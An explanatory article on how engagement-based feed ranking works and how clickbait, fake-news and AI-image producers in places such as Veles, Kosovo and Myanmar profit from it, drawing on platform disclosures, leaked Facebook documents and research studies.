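# Clickbait, fake news and engagement-based feed ranking

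## How does a feed choose what to show?

Engagement-based ranking orders the posts in a social media feed mainly by how likely each user is to act on them. Engagement means any such action on a single item, including a click, like, comment, share, or time spent watching. Most large platforms now rank this way. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) dates the change to 2016 at Instagram and Twitter (now X) and to 2021 at Reddit. Earlier feeds often showed the newest posts first, and when platforms kept some users on such feeds in experiments, those users spent less time there. The paper grew out of a daylong workshop with people from seven large platforms, three universities and a research institute, and some of its claims rest on what participants reported about their own companies.

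Producers, meaning anyone who makes or reposts content for a feed, range from newspapers to anonymous networks of pages. Many earn money from attention. Some have learned which kinds of posts rank highly, so they produce clickbait, invented news and copied filler. The steps a post goes through in the ranking explain why this works.

### From the pool of posts to a score

Meta, which owns Facebook, describes four steps for ranking posts from friends, groups and followed pages. The system gathers the recent posts that a user could see, leaving out those that Meta has flagged for breaking its rules. It collects signals about each post, the account behind it and the user. More than 100 models use these signals to predict how the user would respond to the post, such as by commenting on it, sharing it or watching its video for a certain time. The system then combines the predictions into one number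 per post and sorts the posts by that number. It adds recommended posts from strangers, and advertisements, at the end.

X mixes in strangers' posts earlier. According to the description X published with its code, the For You feed draws candidates from accounts the user follows and from a search across the whole platform, and a single model ranks both sets together. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* puts the pool at a few thousand posts, of which 35 reach the user, but it is a weak source because it is a blogger's reading of the code with AI help.

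The predictions are based largely on past engagement, both the user's own with similar posts and other people's with the post being ranked. Meta's signals include how often the user has shared other content of the same type or from the same page. Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code* reports that the version of its model X published in January 2026 looks at the last 128 posts a user engaged with. Facebook's system also counts a post's likes and comments, and uses the ratio of clicks, likes and comments to views. A post that gets many clicks from its first viewers can therefore get a higher click prediction for later ones, regardless of what the first viewers thought of it after clicking.

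A formula called the value function turns the predictions into a score. At its core is a weighted sum:

score = w(click) × P(click) + w(comment) × P(comment) + w(share) × P(share) + …

Here P is the probability that this user will take the action on this post, and w is a weight that the platform sets. Cunningham and colleagues note that a full ranking algorithm often has hundreds more terms, or weights that change with the context.

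X published its working weights in August 2026. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian-language news report, lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply and 20 for sharing the post by copied link. Some weights are negative: −43.2 for pressing "not interested", −58.8 for muting the author and −234 for reporting the post. Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that a particular viewer will take that action, not the number of people who already have. X's developers added a note saying so after some readers of the code divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report wipes out 468 likes. Reports are on average more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so their weight has to be large to noticeably affect the score. If a viewer had a 3% chance of liking a post and a 0.003% chance of reporting it (invented figures), the like would add 0.015 to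 the score and the report would subtract about 0.007.

Weights also change over time. In the formula Twitter released in 2023, a reply was worth 27 retweets, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. In the 2026 weights, a reply is worth five retweets.

Most platforms give substantial weight to quality scores as well as engagement. A quality score is a rating of an item that is the same for every user, such as a spam score or a clickbait score. It may come from paid human raters, a classifier trained on their labels, or a fixed rule. One of Facebook's signals compares a web domain's popularity on Facebook with its popularity on the internet as a whole, which helps identify sites that get almost all their traffic from Facebook.

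A poor quality score can lead a platform to demote a post, which means ranking it lower so that fewer people see it, without removing it. Facebook also uses engagement predictions this way, ranking a post lower when it predicts a high chance that the user will hide it, report it or react to it with anger. After computing the sum, X multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75 and cuts the score of each additional post from the same author. X also has spam labels that stop a post from being recommended to people who don't follow its author, while followers can still see it.

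### A worked example

In this invented example, a platform gives a click a weight of 1, a comment 10 and a share 20, and has two posts to rank for one user. One has an honest headline, and the other is clickbait, which more people open but slightly fewer share.

| | Click (weight 1) | Comment (weight 10) | Share (weight 20) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest post, probability | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.004 | |
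| Honest post, contribution | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.08 | **0.17** |
| Clickbait post, probability | 0.09 | 0.010 | 0.003 | |
| Clickbait post, contribution | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.06 | **0.25** |

The clickbait ranks first. Its comments may well be complaints about the headline, but P(comment) covers any comment, friendly or not.

Adjusting the weights is a clumsy way to fix this ranking. If the platform dropped comments from the sum, the clickbait would still lead by 0.15 to 0.12. If it kept comments and changed only the weight on shares, that weight would have to rise from 20 to more than 100 before the honest post ranked higher. A quality score is more direct, since multiplying the clickbait post's score by anything less than 0.68 reverses the order. But this works only if a classifier identifies the post as clickbait.

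### What platforms maximise

Whether platforms maximise engagement, as is often said, depends on which decision is meant. Cunningham and colleagues separate four levels at which a metric can serve as an objective.

| Level | What the metric decides | Typical metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Company goal | Whether a team or the whole company is doing well | Daily active users, revenue, share of views that go to rule-breaking posts |
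| Team goal | What a team's changes achieved over 6 to 12 months, against a holdout (users who did not get the changes) | Change in posts viewed, in daily active users, in quality |
| Launch test | Whether to release one change, after an experiment of one to two weeks | Change in clicks, in posts viewed, in quality |
| Term in the value function | Which post ranks above which | Predicted probability of a click, predicted quality |

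The claim that feeds optimize for engagement is close to true of the value function, since predicted engagement makes up most of a post's score on most large platforms. It is partly true of launch tests, which count clicks along with other measures. It is mostly wrong about company goals, which are usually revenue and retention. Retention means whether users keep coming back, and companies measure it by figures such as daily active users.

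A company can want to retain users and still rank clickbait at the top, because its value function is only loosely connected to that goal. Nobody can observe how much one post adds to a user's loyalty next year, so the value function has to use proxies such as clicks and comments. It is also hard to find the weights on these proxies that would best serve retention. Experiments need many users and a long time, and a platform can try only a few of the possible combinations. Estimates from ordinary usage data are more precise but biased, because people who comment a lot differ from other users in ways the data do not record. A two-week launch test is much more likely to detect extra clicks than a gradual loss of users over a year.

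For producers only the lowest level matters directly. Daily active users do not appear in the score of any post.

### Clickbait, fake news and engagement bait

Clickbait is a headline or thumbnail that wins clicks by withholding or exaggerating what is in the content. Facebook once defined it more narrowly, as a headline that urges people to click without telling them much about what they will see. That leaves out headlines that give plenty of information but exaggerate it. In 2014 Ben Smith, then editor-in-chief of BuzzFeed, used the word only for headlines that are dishonest about the article. He considered a sentimental headline that delivers what it promises to be just a good headline. The definition here is broader than either, but it still requires a gap between the promise and the content, so a headline isn't clickbait just because it is catchy.

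Fake news is a fabricated story that its producer presents as news reporting. Engagement bait is a post that asks for or provokes likes, comments or shares to rank higher.

Clickbait, fake news and engagement bait describe different features of a post, so one post can fit several of these terms or only one. Suppose a town council has voted to shorten a library's opening hours. "You won't believe what the council just did to this library" is clickbait about a true story. "Council to close library in March" is fake news if someone made the closure up, even though the headline is plain. "Share if you would fight for this library" is engagement bait, and it may contain no claim that anyone could check. A post that combined an invented closure, a teasing headline and a plea to share would fit all three terms.

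Clickbait, engagement bait and fabrication raise a post's score in different ways. Clickbait mainly raises the probability of a click, while engagement bait aims at comments and shares, which often carry much larger weights. Fabrication can raise any of these probabilities, because a producer who invents a story can choose the version people will find hardest to ignore. Clickbait and fabrication also require different detection methods, since a classifier that looks for teasing headlines will miss a false story with a plain headline, and a fact-checker will find nothing to correct in a true story with a teasing one.

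### In what sense such content is an adversary

A feed's ranking mistakes change what producers post next, unlike a weather forecaster's mistakes, which don't affect the weather. Manipulated content is adversarial to the ranking model in the sense that people make it in response to the ranking, and it is most common where the ranking is wrong.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a value function overrates one kind of post, which makes up 1 in 100 candidates. Sorting by score already gives these posts more than their share of the top places. Producers then see in their own statistics that these posts reach more people, so they make more of them, until they are 10 or 20 in 100 candidates. If the errors were random, overestimates and underestimates would roughly cancel out over many posts. But once producers seek out the overrated kind, overestimates accumulate, and adding more posts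 doesn't cancel them.

A feed can rank clickbait first even when its predictions are accurate. In the worked example, the prediction of 0.09 for the clickbait post may be exactly right, since 9% of such users really would click. The mistake is to assume that users should see a post because they are likely to click it. Better training data would make the 0.09 more exact but leave the clickbait in first place. Better data does help when producers corrupt the predictions themselves, for instance by using fake accounts to inflate a post's likes.

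Platforms plan for gaming, meaning effort that raises engagement but doesn't benefit the user, or even harms the user. Meta publishes less about the signals it uses for demotion, to guard against abuse. When X opened its ranking algorithm to the public in August 2026, it held back the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules, Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* named gaming as a risk of disclosure when Twitter first published ranking code in 2023. Secrecy gives only limited protection, because a producer can try two headlines on the same story and see which spreads further without reading any code.

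Economists would call this pattern Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in the 1970s. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. Clicks were a fair sign of interest when nobody wrote headlines for a ranking model. Once reach depended on clicks, producers had a reason to raise them in whatever way was easiest, which is seldom writing a better article.

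In machine learning, "adversarial example" usually has a narrower meaning. An attacker alters the pixels of a photograph too slightly for a person to notice, and an image classifier that had labelled it correctly now gives the wrong answer. Clickbait works on the person, and the model that predicts a click is often correct. This makes the usual defence hard to transfer. Engineers can train an image classifier on altered photographs because everyone agrees on what the photographs show, but people disagree about whether a headline that stretches the facts a little is clickbait.

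## Who makes clickbait and fake news for feeds, and how does it pay?

Much of the clickbait and fake news in feeds comes from small businesses, some of them just one person with a few websites, that earn their money from advertising. Many operate far from their readers, in places where advertising money from abroad compares well with local wages. They rarely have reporters to pay, and a feed that ranks by predicted engagement can show their posts to people who have never heard of them.

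### How a visit turns into money

The simplest version of the business is a website and a social media page. The producer fills the website with adverts and posts links to it in the feed. An advertising network, such as Google's AdSense, sells the space automatically. It places adverts as each visitor's page loads, charges the advertisers and passes a share of the money to the producer, who doesn't have to find advertisers or persuade them that the site is any good. Newspapers sell much of their online advertising in a similar way, but they also have to pay for reporting.

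Site owners usually reckon their income per thousand visits. The profit on one post is then:

profit = (visits ÷ 1,000) × income per thousand visits − cost of making the post

Suppose, with invented figures, that a copied story costs $1 to post and its adverts earn $5 per thousand visits. The story covers its cost after 200 visits, and after 1,000 the producer has made a $4 profit. An article that took a reporter two days and cost $400 would need 80,000 visits to break even.

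Low costs also let a producer post many stories and profit from a few successes without knowing in advance which they will be. Suppose the same producer posts 100 stories for $100. If 95 of them bring 100 visits each and the other five bring 20,000 each, the adverts earn $547.50, including $500 from those five.

Posting the same story on several pages raises profits further. In *How Facebook and Google fund global misinformation*, an investigation for *MIT Technology Review*, Hao (2021) reports that this could as much as double the number of Facebook users who clicked. In the first example, doubling the clicks would raise the profit from $4 to $9, since the second posting costs almost nothing.

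Facebook also made money from this trade. Its Instant Articles programme, launched in 2015, opened articles inside the Facebook app instead of on the publishers' websites. If a publisher also joined Facebook's advertising network, Facebook could place adverts in the articles and keep 30% of the revenue. The large American and European publishers who joined first soon lost interest because they could earn more elsewhere. In 2016 Facebook began accepting publishers in the Global South, with little quality control at first. According to an internal report that Hao obtained, as many as 60% of the domains in the programme were at one point using the spammy writing tactics of clickbait farms. Many farms also earned money from Google.

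### Veles and Myanmar

Veles, a town in what is now North Macedonia, became known for this business during the 2016 US presidential election, when people there ran websites about American politics for American readers. Hao reports that farms of this kind in Macedonia and Kosovo got their income from AdSense. *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* (Appel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how groups in North Macedonia used the election as a hot-button issue to get attention and then made money from the clicks.

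Elections suit the business well because many people follow them closely and a candidate's supporters often share stories that flatter their side. A site owner who invents or copies such stories has no reporting costs. American visitors also tend to be worth more to advertisers than visitors from poorer countries, so a site owner in Veles could expect to earn more from a reader in Ohio than from one in Skopje. The work required little knowledge of American politics. Hao writes that later operators, following the Macedonian and Kosovan example, realised they didn't need to understand a country's local context or its language.

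Appel and colleagues note that most of what is known about such groups comes from journalists' investigations and one qualitative study, because researchers often dismissed the groups as spam. Much of the Veles story therefore depends on what the site owners chose to tell their interviewers.

According to Hao, a clickbait producer in Myanmar who found a formula that worked could make thousands of US dollars a month, or ten times the average monthly salary, and Facebook paid the money directly. At a hypothetical rate of $5 per thousand visits, earning $3,000 a month would take 600,000 visits. Someone who posts the same celebrity story on a dozen pages can reach that number much more easily than a small newspaper can.

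The timing suggests that payments from Facebook's Instant Articles severely hurt Myanmar's legitimate publishers. In 2015, they ran six of the ten websites with the most engagement on Facebook in the country. Facebook opened Instant Articles to publishers worldwide in 2016. Legitimate publishers ran only two of the top ten websites in 2017 and none in 2018. This comparison can't separate the effect of the new income from everything else that changed in Myanmar over those years. But fake news and clickbait websites took their places, and such sites would be expected to gain when cheap content starts to earn money.

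### Page networks in Kosovo and North Macedonia

Three years after the Veles sites became famous, operators in the same region had a far larger American audience. Jeff Allen, then a data scientist at Facebook and later one of Cunningham's co-authors, described the operation in an internal report in October 2019, which *MIT Technology Review* published in September 2021. People in Kosovo and North Macedonia were running about 15,000 Facebook pages with mostly American audiences, according to a blog post by the Guild of Scientific Troubadours (2021) quoting the magazine's summary. Together the pages reached 140 million US users a month. Counted as a single page, they would have been the largest on Facebook by 40%, according to Salon's *Facebook allowed trolls to reach 140 million Americans a month* (2021).

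The single-page comparison is a little misleading because the 15,000 pages had many different owners. Reach also counts a person who saw one post in a month the same as a person who saw hundreds. Even so, the networks had a strong position with the communities they mainly targeted, which were Christians, Black Americans and Native Americans. Cunningham and colleagues summarise Allen's finding that foreign administrators ran a substantial share of these communities' most popular pages and groups.

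Their main tactic was to copy posts that already had high engagement rates. This takes even less work than writing clickbait, and it is less risky because people have already commented on or shared the original. Since the ranking model learns from past engagement, a post that did well with one group of Christian users is reasonably likely to do well with another.

Three-quarters of the users who saw posts from these farms had never followed any of the pages, which Hao attributes to Facebook's recommendation system. If that share applies to the whole 140 million, about 105 million Americans a month saw the networks' posts without following any of their pages. The operators could reach an audience one post at a time, without first building the reputation a newspaper needs to attract many subscribers, so their follower counts would have been a poor measure of their reach.

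Allen's report was his fourth and last on the subject in a year and a half. He left Facebook the same month, partly out of frustration that its leaders had "effectively ignored" the research, according to the former employee who supplied the report. In 2021, the magazine's reporters found that five of the pages Allen had named were still active.

Hao and Allen then looked for similar operations elsewhere, using a program Allen wrote to find pages that posted in close coordination and targeted speakers of languages used mainly outside the operators' own country. They kept the groups of pages connected to one of Facebook's payment programmes and found more than 2,000 pages run from Cambodia and Vietnam, as well as over 400 foreign-run pages with mainly American audiences. Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, called the analysis flawed and said that many of the pages had never earned money on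 Facebook. Hao accepts that the pages counted were linked to the programmes but not proven to have earned money. The count is better evidence that the business had spread than of how much anyone made from it.

### Pages of AI-generated images

Image generators reduced the cost of a new post to almost nothing. An operator who once had to find a popular photograph to copy can now type a description and get a picture that nobody has posted before. People call these pictures AI slop when operators mass-produce them with little effort to collect engagement.

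DiResta and Goldstein (2024) show in *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth* that spammers and scammers were already gaining significant traction with such images. Facebook's feed sometimes recommended the images, without labels, to users who did not follow the pages and did not realise that the images were artificial. The page operators seemed to want profit or clout rather than to promote an ideology. Stanford Internet Observatory's *How Spammers, Scammers and Creators Leverage AI-Generated Images on Facebook*, which summarises an early version of the paper, describes operators who made surreal pictures to attract engagement. Many people had instead expected AI images to cause trouble mainly by inserting false information into politics.

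A surreal picture is valuable to the operator because it collects likes, comments and shares. It is not fake news in the sense used here, because it doesn't pretend to be reporting, and it may not be clickbait either, since users see all of it in the feed without clicking. A picture needs little or no translation, so the operator can know even less about the audience than a site owner in Veles did.

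Suppose, again with invented figures, that an operator generates 1,000 images a month at 2 cents each, for a total of $20. An advert-filled website that earns $5 per thousand visits would cover that with 4,000 visits. Even if 990 of the images attract no visits, the other ten need to bring in only 400 each. Clickbait operators were already automating their work before image generators arrived. In 2021 Hao described cheap tools that helped them create and distribute articles in bulk. Image generators extended this to pictures, and video generators are doing the same for clips, which cost more to film than articles cost to copy.

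A picture in a feed carries none of the operator's own adverts, so the operator needs a second step to make money from the attention. The operator can use the page to send people to an advert-filled website, defraud some of the followers, or sell the page. Victoire Rio, a digital rights researcher who works on Myanmar, told Hao there was evidence of a black market in large Facebook audiences. Some platforms also pay producers for popular posts, so the producers don't need a website.

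Some people make money from AI slop, but how much of it there is in feeds is much less certain. Researchers can count only the images they recognise as artificial, and they miss more of them as the generators improve. Counting the pages that post slop is also a poor measure, because a few posts may get most of the views. DiResta and Goldstein showed that the feed carried such images to people who had not chosen to see them, but not what share of the average user's feed they take up. Their evidence also dates from 2024, when generated video was much less convincing than it is now.

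### How many people such networks reach

Appel and colleagues studied 49 networks that Meta had removed for misleading people about who was behind them. All the networks targeted US users between late June 2020 and mid-February 2021, which included the presidential election. Meta classed 13 as political influence operations and 36 as financially motivated. Appel and colleagues had Meta's records of what users saw, while outside researchers usually have to infer who saw a post from who followed the account or shared the post.

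At least 37 million adult Facebook users in the US, or 15% of those active in the period, saw content from one of the networks. On Instagram the figure was 3 million, or 2%. The financial networks reached 27.7 million Facebook users and the political ones reached 15.3 million, with some people seeing both.

Most of these people saw few of the networks' posts. The average viewer saw fewer than five on Facebook in nearly eight months, counting any post that was on the screen for more than a quarter of a second. Appel and colleagues also had detailed records for a group of users who had agreed to take part in research. Among those who saw any of the networks' posts in the 41 days before the election, these posts made up 0.3% of the political content they saw on Facebook. At the 99th percentile, the share was about 3%.

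Three of the networks reached more than 70% of all the people who saw any of the networks' content. The largest belonged to Rally Forge, an American marketing firm that ran fake profiles on behalf of Turning Point USA, a conservative non-profit. The other two were run from Kosovo for money and appeared to use politics to attract people. According to Meta's case notes, in the supplement to *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections*, one of the Kosovo networks had taken over a comedy page, where it posted memes and links to websites with content copied from Fox News. Some users commented that the page had been hacked. The other used a fake American profile to run pages and post links to an advert-filled website of articles copied from American outlets. The business was much the same as in Veles, though these networks copied articles, while others had invented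 them.

The table compares the three networks with one from Pakistan that had many more accounts. People who saw a network's posts both ways are counted in both middle columns, so those columns add up to more than the total.

| Network | Facebook profiles, pages and groups | Users who saw its posts directly | Users who saw them through outsiders' reshares | Total users reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
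| Rally Forge (political) | 261 | 1.3 million | 13.0 million | 13.4 million |
| Kosovo, hacked comedy page (financial) | 7 | 3.6 million | 7.7 million | 10.5 million |
| Kosovo, fake American profile (financial) | 13 | 0.5 million | 9.4 million | 9.7 million |
| Pakistan (financial) | 676 | 2.3 million | 0.2 million | 2.4 million |

The Pakistani network had almost 100 times as many accounts as the first Kosovan one but reached less than a quarter as many people. The difference came from users outside the networks who reshared their posts. Only 5.67% of the Facebook users who saw content from any of the 49 networks reshared it, but their friends and followers then saw it too, and some of them also reshared it.

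Resharing gives the producer free distribution beyond what the feed already provides. The next person also sees that a friend or a familiar page has passed the post on, which may make the deception harder to spot. In Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Is that political post real—or a money-making scam?*, Jennifer Pan, one of the lead researchers, argues that researchers need to find out why certain users spread the material, as well as focusing on the networks. She wonders whether these users would behave differently if they knew that a post came from someone trying to make money.

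The study doesn't show what made the successful posts spread. A network that many people reshare will have a large reach almost by definition, so the pattern in the table doesn't show whether the operators had better material, picked better targets or were lucky. Appel and colleagues could not tell whether the networks deliberately sought out accounts with many followers. They also looked at experiments that gave some users a feed without reshares or a chronological feed. Both groups saw less from the networks, but they also used Facebook less, and too few participants had seen any of the networks' posts to separate the effect of the changed feed from the effect of using Facebook less.

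Appel and colleagues' figure of 37 million is far below Allen's 140 million, even though Allen's is for a single month, because the two studies counted different things. Allen included all the pages with mostly American audiences that he could trace to Kosovo and North Macedonia, whatever they posted about. Appel and colleagues included a financial network only if Meta had removed it and an informal task force at the company had noticed it posting about US politics. Their figure is a lower bound even for networks of that kind, since Meta will not have caught all of them and no longer had most of the data on three of those it caught.

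The study also relies on Meta's judgement of which accounts belonged to which network and what each network was for. The researchers asked how Meta made these decisions and got only a general description. They also could not check independently whether the data were complete. Meta paid for the research and employed some of the authors, although three academics, including Pan, had the final say over the paper. Meta did not compensate these three for taking part, but Pan declares research funding and an honorarium from the company, and another of the three owns Meta shares.

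Some of these networks may have earned very little. US users saw the financial networks' posts about 119 million times on Facebook. If 2% of those views led to a visit, and a thousand visits earned $5 (both rates are invented), the 36 networks would have made about $12,000 in total. The true figure could easily be several times larger, and the networks may have had other audiences and other income. But the rates would have to be much higher to provide a good living for 36 separate groups, and the two largest Kosovan networks probably took most of the money.

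### Profit or politics?

Press reports on Allen's findings called the operators troll farms, a term that suggests propaganda. David Agranovich, Facebook's director of global threat disruption, objected that they were "financially motivated spammers, not overt influence ops", and said that conflating the two helped no one. Meta discloses the political networks it removes but often doesn't disclose the financial ones.

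In principle, political operators want an audience for a particular message, while spammers will post any message that attracts an audience. According to Meta, political operators also tend to put effort into creating believable personas, such as a fictitious journalist with a website and a history, whereas spammers more often run large numbers of crude accounts and do little to disguise them.

The posts themselves are a much poorer guide to who runs a page and why. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Kosovo Blue Lives Takedown* describes roughly nine Facebook pages, with 312,000 followers, that mostly posted in support of American police officers. The people behind them were in Kosovo and probably wanted money, though names such as "I Support The Police US Not Criminals" made the pages look like the work of activists. Another group of pages, run partly from North Macedonia, posted about women's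 and LGBTQ rights and sent readers to websites with adverts from Google and Facebook. Its posts became more sharply political around events such as the 2020 election and the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Its operators may well have cared about the causes, as Hao concedes, but the money gave them a reason to post the same things even if they didn't.

Observers can know who a producer is and still get its motive wrong. Before the 2016 presidential election in the Philippines, a company called Twinmark Media switched from celebrity news to promoting Rodrigo Duterte, who won. Many people assumed that politicians had hired it. Former employees told journalists and researchers that they had tried different material and found that pro-Duterte posts did best. This is only their own account, and people who had taken political money might prefer this explanation. But it fits the economics,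 since a company that earns its money from clicks can profit from supporting a popular candidate without being hired to do so.

Pages started for profit can also attract political money. Hao reports that political operatives sometimes pay spammers to publish propaganda on their pages, or buy the pages outright. A page that has posted animal pictures for two years can then start posting about an election to the same followers. Political operators also build audiences of their own with posts about celebrities and animals before turning to their real subject. In the Veles case, there is a hint of early foreign political interest. Meta.mk, a North Macedonian news site, reported that an employee of the Internet Research Agency, the Russian company known for running fake American accounts, made a working visit to the country in June 2015. The visit doesn't show that she met or paid any site owners.

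Rally Forge is also hard to classify by motive. Meta classed its network as political, but Rally Forge was a marketing firm working for a client, and its workers posted for pay. Arguably, only the client had a political motive, while the firm and its workers were doing it for money.

A producer's source of money is a better guide than its posts to whether it is a spammer or a political operation. A spammer has to earn back more than the posts cost, while someone with a political sponsor does not. According to Meta, Rally Forge spent about $1.15 million on Facebook adverts, possibly over a longer period than the study covered. It is hard to see how a website full of adverts could have recovered that. Such spending is not conclusive, because some spammers also buy adverts to build an audience, and outsiders seldom see the finances of either kind of producer. Cutting off advertising income should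 drive out producers who are only there for the money, but political sponsors can keep funding the others.

People looking at a feed can see little difference between posts made for money and posts made for political ends. The financial and political networks of 2020 reached similar people, who were older, more conservative and heavier users of Facebook than average. In Myanmar, fake stories about Muslims spread before and during the military's 2017 violence against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. Hao writes that it is still unclear whether those stories came mainly from political actors or from people who wanted clicks.

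Appel and colleagues could not determine whether the networks changed anyone's mind. They had enough data to examine only two networks, both financial. Survey participants who had seen the networks' posts were worse at telling true information from false, but most of that gap disappeared once the researchers adjusted for pre-existing differences, such as political views and media habits. Unmeasured differences could be hiding an effect or causing the small gap that remained.

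## How do producers adapt to what a ranking rewards?

Producers learn what the value function rewards from their own statistics, because they can't see the function at work and few of them read the code when a platform publishes it. They try several versions of a post, drop the ones that do badly and make more of the ones that do well. Other producers copy the successes, as the page networks in Kosovo and North Macedonia did.

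Producers can adapt by trying many versions and keeping what succeeds, even if nobody understands why it succeeded. Suppose a producer writes 25 headlines for one article and keeps the one that gets the most clicks. This makes the headline more clickable without making the article more useful. The winning headline may be clearer than the others, which also helps readers, or it may just tease or exaggerate. Click counts don't distinguish between these cases. Teasing is possible with almost any story, while a clear headline gets clicks only if the story is interesting. With enough attempts, producers are therefore likely to find whatever the value function overrates.

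### Headline tests at Upworthy

Upworthy, a website founded in 2012 that spread its stories through social media, routinely searched for the headlines that drew the most clicks. Its editors often had to propose 25 headlines for a story and then test the most promising ones on the site. Each visitor saw one version at random, and the editors compared the click rates. At its peak, Upworthy reached more people than the *New York Times*.

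In one test, four headlines for the same story about cannabis had click rates between 0.58% and 0.94%. Some of that gap may be luck, because the average headline in these tests got about 3,800 views. At those rates, that would mean about 22 clicks for the weakest headline and 36 for the strongest. An editor who always picks the headline with the highest click rate will therefore sometimes pick one that was only lucky.

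Patterns show up more reliably across thousands of tests. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) analysed an archive of 22,743 Upworthy experiments with about 105,000 headlines. They kept the 12,448 experiments that passed filters fixed in advance, with 2.8 million clicks in total. They used a standard word list to count the positive and negative words in each headline, and compared headlines for the same story.

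In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each additional positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes, so one more negative word would raise the average click rate from 1.39% to about 1.42%. The producer would get 32 extra clicks per 100,000 views, a small gain, at no expense.

The experiments randomised which headline each visitor saw, but editors chose the wording, so headlines with more negative words may also have differed in other ways, such as by being more specific. Robertson and colleagues adjusted for length and reading difficulty, and two other word lists gave similar results. The word counts are still crude, since the second most common "positive" word was "pretty", which can also mean "fairly". The data are therefore better evidence that visitors preferred negatively worded headlines than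 that the negative words caused the extra clicks.

Upworthy's editors did not make their headlines as negative as they could have. Positive words were slightly more common than negative ones, at 2.83% of all words against 2.62%. Upworthy's later stories had lower click rates than its early ones, which suggests that its headline style worked best while it was new. A producer who relies on such a style has to keep looking for new ones.

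### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Upworthy's tests measured what visitors clicked on its own website, where no feed ranking affected the result. It is easier to see how producers adapt when a feed changes its ranking, because they then have to discover what the new ranking rewards. The best-documented case is Facebook's 2018 change.

That January, Facebook began to prioritize what friends and family shared and to show less from publishers and brands, according to Reuters' *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed 'More Meaningful'* (2018). Mosseri (2018), then head of the feed, wrote in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here's What's Changing* that the aim was to make the feed "more about connecting with people and less about consuming media in isolation". Facebook would predict which posts a user might want to discuss with friends and rank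 those higher. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said that research had linked passive watching to worse well-being and that he expected people to spend less time on Facebook.

Internal documents revealed in 2021 that Facebook also had a commercial reason. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) report in their *Wall Street Journal* investigation, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017. Staff feared that people would eventually stop using Facebook.

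The company devised a points system to measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, and arranged the feed to produce as many points as possible.

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment counted as significant if it had at least five "tokens", which are roughly words. Facebook then adjusted the points for how close the two people were, multiplying them by 0.5 if the people only belonged to the same group and by 0.3 if they were strangers.

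Staff worked out these weights in just over a month, using surveys of more than 69,000 people in five countries, according to *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz's CNN report on the documents. Respondents cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction, and many placed little value on reshares of their posts. A reshare with enough added text still earned 30 points. Staff do not seem to have asked about the content of posts or comments, so an insult could earn as many points as a compliment of the same length.

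Facebook's ranking gave a five-word comment from one stranger to another 9 points, against 0.3 for a like, which made arguments between strangers valuable to publishers. In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, complained to Facebook about the success of a BuzzFeed post, "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people who criticised BuzzFeed or argued with each other about race. If all the comments were between strangers and long enough to count, they would have earned 144,000 points, the same as 480,000 likes between strangers.

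### How publishers and parties responded

Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". He said the new ranking favoured junk science, disturbing news, gross images and racial arguments, while BuzzFeed's posts about animals and self-care struggled to spread. He had a financial interest, since BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018 compared with the previous six months. But Facebook's own researchers found some support for his complaint. In November 2018 they reported that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments, as did posts linking to 13 other popular publishers and websites. This correlation doesn't show that either caused the other, since upsetting news may attract both clicks and angry comments.

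In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported that political parties in several European countries had told the company about a similar pressure. The social media team of a Polish party estimated that its posts had gone from half positive and half negative to 80% negative, explicitly because of the change. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works". The researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India.

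The Polish figure is the best-known number, but it is an estimate by the people who wrote the posts. Neither Hagey and Horwitz nor Metz reports a count of the party's posts before and after the change. The explanation also comes only from the party, and politicians who wanted to attack their opponents anyway would find it convenient to blame Facebook. But the admission was unflattering, and parties in several countries independently gave much the same explanation.

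Outside measurements come closer to counting how producers adapted, but they don't establish that the ranking was the cause. Nieman Lab describes a 2019 report by NewsWhip, a company that tracks social media, which found that articles on abortion, religion and guns had risen on Facebook and that many pages drew mainly angry reactions. The report measured which articles succeeded rather than what publishers produced, and Nieman Lab points out that such articles might have risen even without help from the ranking. In Spain, another company counted a 43% increase over 15 months in insults and threats on public Facebook pages about social and political debate. But its count began after clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, before Facebook's change, and that conflict is an obvious explanation for the increase.

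There is therefore fairly good evidence that producers believed the ranking rewarded anger and said they were adapting to it. The evidence is much weaker on how much their output changed, and weaker still on how much of any change the ranking caused. Counting the same parties' posts before and after January 2018, alongside their posts on a platform that had not changed its ranking, would help answer both questions.

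### Why Facebook's own test could miss the effect

Facebook withheld the new ranking from a group of users, and Cunningham and colleagues cite leaked documents on the results. In 2018, the new ranking increased the number of people who reported the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between those with the new ranking and a group that had gone six months without it. Tests in August 2018 showed that the change also helped the business by slowing the decline in comments and mostly increasing the number of daily users.

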